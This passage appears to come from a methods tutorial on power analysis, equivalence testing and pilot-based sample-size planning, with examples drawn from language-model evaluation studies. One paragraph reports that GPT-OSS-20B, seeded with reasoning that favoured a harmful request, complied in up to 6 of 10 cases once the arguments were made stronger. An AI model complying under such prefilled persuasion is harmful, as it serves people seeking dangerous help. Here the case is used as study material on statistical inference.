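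This case shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that an effect of size *d* is possible and that the score has a stable variance. A ratio has no stable variance when its denominator may be zero, so Nadaf reports a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero.

Reblitz-Richardson also used the power calculation to correctly predict a failure. A table prepared before a later analysis with 42 pairs listed a similar ratio as likely to remain unresolved, and the ratio's interval included zero, running from −0.07 to 0.39. All these examples come from one programme and a handful of models, and Reblitz-Richardson admits that the paper can list only the failures that someone caught.

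An estimate smaller than the detectable effect can still be statistically significant, though the detectable effect is easily mistaken for the significance threshold. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 70% of the detectable effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, one comparison has an estimate of 0.214 standard deviations and a detectable effect of 0.222. Its 95% interval runs from 0.059 to 0.368, which excludes zero.

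Using the detectable effect to compare two results is worse, because the verdict can depend on the number of pairs. Reblitz-Richardson first drew a conclusion from 11 pairs because one intervention's effect exceeded its detectable effect and another's didn't, then withdrew it after a direct comparison with 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, the detectable change in refusal was 0.024, and one intervention changed refusal by 0.028. With 11 pairs and the same variance, the detectable change would have been 0.034, so the same 0.028 change would have fallen below it. To show that two effects differ, a study has to estimate the difference between them and report an interval for that difference.

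### What a null result permits

Suppose the newspaper runs its study with 126 facts and finds no significant difference. The detectable effect is five points, so it's tempting to conclude that the probe's lead is smaller than that. Whether this follows depends on the result. The standard error is 1.8 points, and these are four possible outcomes:

| Observed lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
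|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | The lead is below 5 points |
| 3 points | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 | Unresolved |
| 4 points | 0.5 to 7.5 | 1.1 to 6.9 | The probe is better, but perhaps by less than 5 points |
| 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 | 6.1 to 11.9 | The probe is better by more than 5 points |

The difference is not significant by an ordinary test in either of the first two rows, but only the first row's interval excludes a five-point lead. The detectable effect is the same in both rows because it describes the study's design. Researchers should therefore report it together with the interval, which describes the result.

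Some researchers calculate power after the study, using the difference they observed. Jarmak rightly calls this circular, because the calculated power depends only on the p-value. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.30 about 18%.

Readers can learn almost nothing from a null result reported without a detectable effect or an interval. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of markets made up of AI agents, reports detectable effects for its null results. In the markets it classes as hard, the median error was 0.28, and the smallest detectable change in that error was 0.38. Even if a change in the agents' instructions had eliminated the error, the study could not have reliably detected the improvement, so the paper calls the null result for these markets uninformative.

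A null result from a small study can look like a discovery. Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B the beginning of a line of reasoning that favoured a harmful request, and the model still refused in all seven cases, so its refusals seemed irreversible. But zero compliance in seven cases is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 43%. When Reblitz-Richardson tried stronger arguments, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test. The first result also applied only to the arguments tested, a limit that a confidence interval doesn't account for.

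Reblitz-Richardson now recommends stating the limit of detection in the sentence that reports a null result. The paper's example, about the directions for refusing a request and for judging it morally, states that no coupling was detectable above a cosine of 0.10, against a threshold of 0.41 for random directions. This is better than declaring the two directions unrelated, but 0.10 is the observed cosine, and the limit of detection is closer to 0.41. Random directions reach 0.41 in 5% of cases, so the test couldn't distinguish a real coupling of 0.3 from chance.

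### Equivalence tests

To claim that two methods are practically equal, a study has to rule out every difference that would matter. If *d* is the smallest such difference, an equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests, one for a difference above *d* and one for a difference below −*d*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that with a 5% error rate for each test, a study establishes equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*d* and *d*. An ordinary test of whether there is any difference corresponds to the 95% interval.

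In the newspaper's study, a lead of one point passes the equivalence test and a lead of three points fails it. A lead of two points with 800 facts passes both the equivalence test and the test for a difference. Its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the probe is better than the text check, but not by enough to justify switching.

The review also describes a minimum-effect test, which is a test of whether the difference is larger than *d*. It needs more families than a test for any difference at all, and the 126 families are enough only for the latter. If the probe's true lead is eight points and the newspaper wants the whole 95% interval to be above five, the relevant distance is three points and the study needs 349 families.

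Testing for equivalence needs its own sample size. If the two methods are exactly equal, the newspaper needs 138 families for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than five points in either direction. If the probe is really two points better, the newspaper needs about 275, because the true difference is closer to the five-point limit. If the newspaper only wants to know whether to switch to the probe, it can leave out the lower limit, since it will keep the text check whether the probe is equally good or much worse. It then needs only 99 families if the methods are equal.

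Researchers need to choose the margin before collecting data, but they don't always do so. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, calculates the margin from its results. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial departure from an AUROC of 0.5 could be statistically significant, so the paper reports the smallest margin within which the test would establish equivalence. For an AUROC above 0.5, this is the distance from 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors. The paper presents not having to choose a margin as an advantage.

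Someone still has to decide whether the margin is small enough, because any study's data will satisfy some margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins in the same way but calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out effects at least that large without declaring equivalence. One of its estimates is −0.088 standard deviations with a bound of 0.174, so a reader who cares only about effects above 0.2 can treat it as negligible. Another estimate has a bound of 0.427, and the paper recommends reading that result as inconclusive.

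## When the pilot variance is itself uncertain

The newspaper's figure of 126 facts depends on a standard deviation of 0.20 estimated from a pilot, and an estimate from a small pilot can be far off. Suppose the pilot had 20 facts. If the differences between the two methods are normally distributed across facts, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.15 to 0.29. The sample-size formula squares the standard deviation, so the newspaper might need from 73 to 268 facts.

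To get this interval, one multiplies the pilot variance by the number of facts minus one, then divides by two values from the chi-squared distribution, which are 32.9 and 8.9 for 20 facts. The interval narrows slowly as the pilot grows:

| Facts in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Facts needed in the final study |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 to 0.37 | 60 to 419 |
| 20 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 73 to 268 |
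| 50 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 88 to 196 |
| 100 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 97 to 170 |

If the true standard deviation is 0.29, a study with 126 facts has only a 48% chance of detecting a five-point lead. A shortfall that large is unlucky, but smaller ones are common. If many newspapers each ran a 20-fact pilot and put the result straight into the formula, their studies would have an average power of about 77%, close to the planned 80%, but one study in ten would have power below 59%.

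Even the 20-fact pilot is enough to show that 30 facts would be too few, but we can't tell from it whether the full study is one the newspaper can easily afford or one that costs three times as much. So Gelman and colleagues go a little too far in thinking that pilots are too noisy to be of any use here, for estimating variation as well as effects.

### More wordings hardly help

The newspaper needs to know how much the probe's lead varies from fact to fact. More paraphrases would be easy to write, but the pilot would still have only 20 facts.

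With 20 facts in four wordings each, the standard error of the pilot's variance estimate is about 32% of the true variance. Doubling the wordings to eight reduces this to 28%, while doubling the facts to 40 reduces it to 23%. Even unlimited wordings of the same 20 facts would reduce it only to 24%.

### Differences that are mostly zero

All these figures assume normally distributed differences, but the differences in probe comparisons are often far from normal. When both methods are right on nearly every item, most differences are zero and a few are large.

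Suppose the probe and the text check agree on 96% of facts, and on the other 4% the probe gets every wording right and the text check gets every wording wrong. The standard deviation is then 0.196, almost the same as before, and the study needs 121 facts. But 44% of 20-fact pilots would contain no facts on which the methods differ. Their standard deviation would be zero, so the formula would give a sample size of zero. A pilot with one such fact would give a sample size of 157, and a pilot with two would give 298.

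If the pilot variance is zero, multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so it's better to put an upper limit on the share of facts where the methods differ. If none of 20 pilot facts shows a difference, the 80% upper limit for that share is 7.7%, which gives a variance of about 0.07 and a study of 224 facts.

### Stein's second sample

Dantzig (1940) proved that when a study fixes its sample size at the start, no useful test has power that is independent of the variance, so the study can't guarantee its power without knowing the variance. In 1945, Charles Stein avoided this problem by drawing the sample in two stages. The variance in the first stage determines the size of the second, and the final test uses the data from both stages but only the first-stage variance. *Internal Pilot Studies*, an annotated bibliography by Szabo, Wang and colleagues (2012), describes his method and many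 that followed it.

For the newspaper, the simplest version works like this:

1. Test 20 facts. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20.
2. In the sample-size formula, replace 1.96 and 0.84 with 2.09 and 0.86, the corresponding values of the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The total is now 140 facts.
3. Test 120 more facts.
4. Average all 140 differences and divide by 0.20/√140. The result is significant if it is above 2.09 or below −2.09.

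This works because, for normally distributed data, the average of the first 20 differences is independent of their standard deviation. Using the standard deviation to choose how many facts to add therefore doesn't bias the average, and the ratio in step 4 follows the t distribution exactly. The false-positive rate is 5%, and the power to detect a five-point lead is at least 80%, whatever the true variance.

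These guarantees hold on average over all the pilots the newspaper might have drawn, not for each one. If the true standard deviation is 0.20 but the pilot estimate is 0.14, the total is only 69 facts and the test uses a standard error that is too small. Studies with that pilot would have a false-positive rate of about 14%, while pilots that overestimate the variance lead to lower rates, which bring the average back down.

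The test also ignores what 120 later facts show about the variance, which an editor may find odd. The textbook *Sequential Statistics* describes Stein's method for confidence intervals of a preset length and remarks that some "waste" of this kind seems necessary. The guarantee also depends on normality, so it wouldn't hold for differences that are mostly zero. Albers (1992), in *Asymptotic Expansions for Two-Stage Rank Tests*, replaced the t test with a rank test, which doesn't need normal data, but the theory for that version is approximate.

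### Planning with an upper limit

A simpler remedy is to run the pilot separately and assume that it underestimates the variance. Browne's *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995) replaces the pilot's standard deviation with an upper confidence limit. For a pilot of 20 facts with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 80% upper limit is 0.235, so the newspaper needs 174 new facts instead of 126.

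Browne's simulations indicate that studies planned with an 80% limit reach their planned power at least 80% of the time. This is because the limit is at or above the true standard deviation for 80% of pilots, and in those cases the study has enough facts. Kieser and Wassmer followed up in 1996 with a mathematical analysis of the same rule.

One of the two 80% figures is the study's power, and the other is the chance that the pilot leads to a study with at least that much power. One pilot in five will therefore lead to a study that is too small. Using a 95% limit would reduce that to one in twenty, but the newspaper would need 236 facts.

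Browne's rule, like Stein's, assumes normal data. It also assumes that the pilot facts are typical of the final ones. If the newspaper pilots on well-known towns and then tests on obscure ones, the upper limit is for the wrong variance. A practical advantage over Stein's method is that the final analysis is an ordinary t test on new facts, so there is no need to explain why the standard error comes from the first 20.

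A larger pilot reduces the safety margin. If a pilot with 50 facts also gave a standard deviation of 0.20, the sample size based on the 80% limit would be 152 facts instead of 174. That saves 22 facts in the final sample but adds 30 to the pilot, so it isn't worthwhile for this purpose alone.

### Re-estimating partway through

Wittes and Brittain proposed in 1990 using the first part of the main study as its pilot, which they call an internal pilot. The newspaper would start with a guess, perhaps a standard deviation of 0.20 from an earlier comparison, and plan for 126 facts. After 63 facts it would recalculate the standard deviation. If this came to 0.25, the formula would give 197 facts, and the newspaper would extend the study to that number. If it came to 0.15, the formula would give 71, but the newspaper would still continue to 126, because in Wittes and Brittain's version the sample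 size can only increase. The minimum useful effect stays at five points throughout.

The final analysis is an ordinary test on all the facts, including the first 63, with the variance calculated from all of them. This gives up Stein's exact guarantee. Wittes and Brittain supported this approach with a simulated example in which the false-positive rate hardly changed and the power could rise considerably.

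*Internal pilot studies I*, a later paper by Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues, calculates the true false-positive rate of the ordinary t test and warns that it may exceed the stated rate. When the internal pilot happens to underestimate the variance, the study adds few facts, so the low estimate keeps much of its weight. When the pilot overestimates the variance, the study adds many facts, which dilute the error. The final variance estimate is therefore slightly too low on average. In a study of about 126 facts whose size may be revised down as well as up, this raises the false-positive rate only from 5% to roughly 5.2%.

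The excess can be larger in small studies. Szabo and colleagues list several corrections, including one by Denne and Jennison that keeps the usual t statistic but counts each later observation as only an eighth of a degree of freedom. This correction controlled both error rates well with as few as five observations in the first stage. They also cite Friede and Kieser, who found more inflation in trials designed to show that one treatment is no worse than another, so researchers who want to show that two methods are equivalent should be more careful.

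Birkett and Day found that an internal pilot with about 20 degrees of freedom did nearly as well as a larger one. Their result is about average error rates and power over many studies. Any one study may still be much too large or too small, which is consistent with the wide interval for 20 facts.

In *Internal pilot studies II*, Zucker, Wittes and colleagues compared the power of Stein's test with that of an idealised Wittes–Brittain test and a theoretical optimum. They recommend Stein's test when the true effect is the one the researcher planned for, even though the test discards information.

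### When pilot families can join the final analysis

Stein's method and the internal pilot include the pilot families in the final result, while Browne's rule excludes them. The cohort order for a confirmatory study also excludes them unless the plan included them from the start. Including them is safe if three conditions hold.

If a researcher changes the method because of the pilot, such as by moving the probe to another layer or rewriting a grading rule, the pilot families become calibration data, and their scores are from the old method.

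Including the pilot facts in the final analysis assumes that nobody looked at the pilot's effect before deciding whether to continue. Suppose the probe is no better than the text check, and the newspaper goes ahead only if a 20-fact pilot shows a lead of at least five points. The pilots that pass have an average lead of about seven points, due entirely to chance. If the newspaper adds 106 new facts and analyses all 126 together, about 8% of the studies that go ahead will find a false difference, instead of 5%. Leaving out the pilot facts brings the rate back to 5%.

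*The rule came first.* A researcher who decides at the end whether to include the pilot can choose whichever version gives the better result.

The second condition is easy to meet if the program that analyses the pilot prints only the root mean square of the differences, which is the same whichever method is ahead. This number slightly overstates the standard deviation because it includes the lead, but a true lead of five points adds only eight facts to the 126.

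Szabo and colleagues define internal pilots in much the same way. Only the sample size may change, the researchers deliberately avoid learning the treatment effect, and they don't plan to stop after the first stage. Clinical trials can often go further and hide which patients got which treatment. In a benchmark study, one person usually has all the scores in a single file, so it helps to write and date the analysis program before running the pilot.

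### A protocol that may put its own study on hold

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a study protocol that deals with many of these problems before any data are collected. The study is designed to measure how the language of a question, of the model's written reasoning and of its answer affects accuracy and cost. It concerns model behaviour rather than internals, and the protocol reports no results from the models. But its items form item families, because each puzzle or maths problem exists in eight languages. The main experiment runs each problem in 22 combinations of question language and reasoning language, and the analysis keeps all of a problem's runs together when it resamples.

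Zhu and Wang choose separate problems for the pilot before seeing any model output. They may use the pilot to set the limits on reasoning length, test the timing equipment and estimate the dependence between related results, but not to choose the languages, models, hypotheses or reporting thresholds. No pilot problem can reappear in the main study, because a program will generate the main study's problems only after the plan is frozen, using a public random number that nobody knows yet.

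Zhu and Wang also set the smallest effects of interest before the pilot, initially two percentage points of accuracy and a 10% difference in resource use, such as time or the number of tokens. No simple formula covers a design with five main hypotheses and shared comparison groups, so they will simulate the whole study, including its corrections for multiple tests. They will use the smallest number of problems at which power reaches 90% for each main hypothesis and headline claim, even at the lower end of a 95% interval.

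That interval allows for randomness in the simulation, which running more simulated studies would reduce, but not for error in the pilot's estimates. If a pilot variance is too low, the planned study will be too small and its estimated power too high, however many studies are simulated. Rerunning the simulation with an upper confidence limit for each variance, as in Browne's rule, would allow for this error.

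An early trial of the simulation, with invented variances, shows how far off the first guess might be. The draft plan's main experiment has 240 problems and 47,520 runs, but the trial reached the required power only at 2,352 problems, or about 466,000 runs. Since no pilot data exist yet, Zhu and Wang treat this as a check on the design and not as a chosen sample size.

If the required sample size exceeds their resources, the researchers will pause data collection rather than lower the standard. This rule is worth writing down early, because by the time a pilot shows that a study needs more resources than they have, researchers have usually spent months on it and are tempted to settle for 70% power.

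### Planning for precision

Some studies don't lead to a decision with a clear threshold. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked people to chat with language models instructed to sound more or less masculine or feminine, then rate them on a scale from 0 to 6. They wanted a curve for each of three models, so they planned for precise estimates instead of the power of one test. They aimed for a 95% interval of at most ±0.30 points around each of the 21 averages (three models at seven levels).

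The newspaper could plan the same way, using (1.96 × 0.20 / 0.03)², or 171, facts to get an interval of three points either side of the average lead. This number depends on the pilot variance as much as the power calculation does, and it rises to 237 with the 80% upper limit.

Fadaei and colleagues had 53 usable participants in their pilot, with five ratings from each. They planned with the largest standard deviation observed in any group, 2.05, rather than the largest estimate from a statistical model fitted to all the ratings, 1.45. They also assumed a correlation of 0.20 between ratings by the same person, although the pilot estimate was only 0.011. In simulations, 1,060 participants was the smallest number they tried that made all 21 intervals narrow enough about 95% of the time.

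The larger standard deviation roughly doubled the sample, because 2.05² is about twice 1.45². In the main study, the standard deviations at the seven levels were between 1.30 and 1.49, so 1.45 would have been about right. The 2.05 was probably due to chance. It may have come from one of the 21 combinations of level and pilot condition, which had only about 13 ratings each. If the true standard deviation were 1.45 in every combination, the largest of the 21 estimates would average about 2.0.

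Fadaei and colleagues still had a good reason for caution. The pilot used one model and no set topics, while the main study had three models and four topic conditions, which might have made the ratings more variable. Their caution required extra participants but gave them narrower intervals. However, taking the largest of many small-group estimates adds a margin of unknown size that grows with the number of groups. An upper confidence limit on a pooled estimate, with a stated allowance for the new conditions, would have been easier to justify.

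The researchers left the pilot out of the final analysis. This was the right choice regardless of the pilot's results, because the pilot sometimes described the chat partner as human or didn't say what it was, while the main study always described it as an AI.

### When only 150 families exist

All these methods assume that the researcher can get more families. Suppose the newspaper has only 150 suitable facts and uses 20 for the pilot, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.20. With the remaining 130, the researcher can detect a lead of about 4.9 points if the true standard deviation is 0.20, and 5.8 points if it is the more cautious 0.235.

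Changing the size of the pilot has little effect on the cautious figure. With the same standard deviation, a pilot of 10 facts would leave more facts for the final test but require a wider safety margin, giving a figure of 6.1 points. A pilot of 30 facts would give 5.8, and one of 40 would give 5.9.

If the newspaper chose Stein's method before the pilot, the 150 facts are enough, because that method needs 140 in total. The newspaper can't switch to Stein's method after seeing the pilot's lead. If it chose Browne's rule, it has three options.

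- *Write more facts.* Browne's rule calls for 174, so the newspaper needs 44 more. At nine units for a fact with four wordings, using the earlier costs, that comes to 396 units. The new facts must resemble the old ones. If the first 150 were the easy ones to find, the other 44 may have a different variance and a different average lead.
- *Accept a larger detectable effect.* The newspaper can run the study with 130 facts, but five points is still the lead that would justify switching. At the cautious variance, the study has a 68% chance of detecting it. This is a reasonable gamble if 44 more facts would cost more than the answer is worth, and an editor should know the odds before agreeing to it.
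- *Call the study exploratory.* The newspaper can then use all 150 facts to compare several layers or wordings, report the intervals and leave the decision for a later study on new facts.

Writing more facts is the best choice when a program or a public register can supply them. When the pool is fixed, for example because only 150 towns have reliable records, the choice depends on what the newspaper would do with an unclear result. If it would keep the text check anyway, the study with 130 facts can only help. If it might take a statistically insignificant result as proof that the probe is no better, it should call the study exploratory.

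The calculation changes if the claim is only about those 150 facts. A random sample of 130 covers most of them, so the standard error for the average over all 150 is 37% of the usual one. The newspaper can't use this smaller standard error, because it wants to check sentences about other towns.

A study planned as confirmatory can also become exploratory. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of the prompts and settings around language models. In the fourth, they made the first model call on the replication data before committing the digital fingerprints meant to fix their prompts. They had registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but they reported all of that study's results as descriptive.

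An exploratory study can still help plan a later one. With 150 facts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 10% below the estimate to 13% above it. A later study that compares the same two methods on the same kind of facts could plan with that estimate and add hardly any safety margin.
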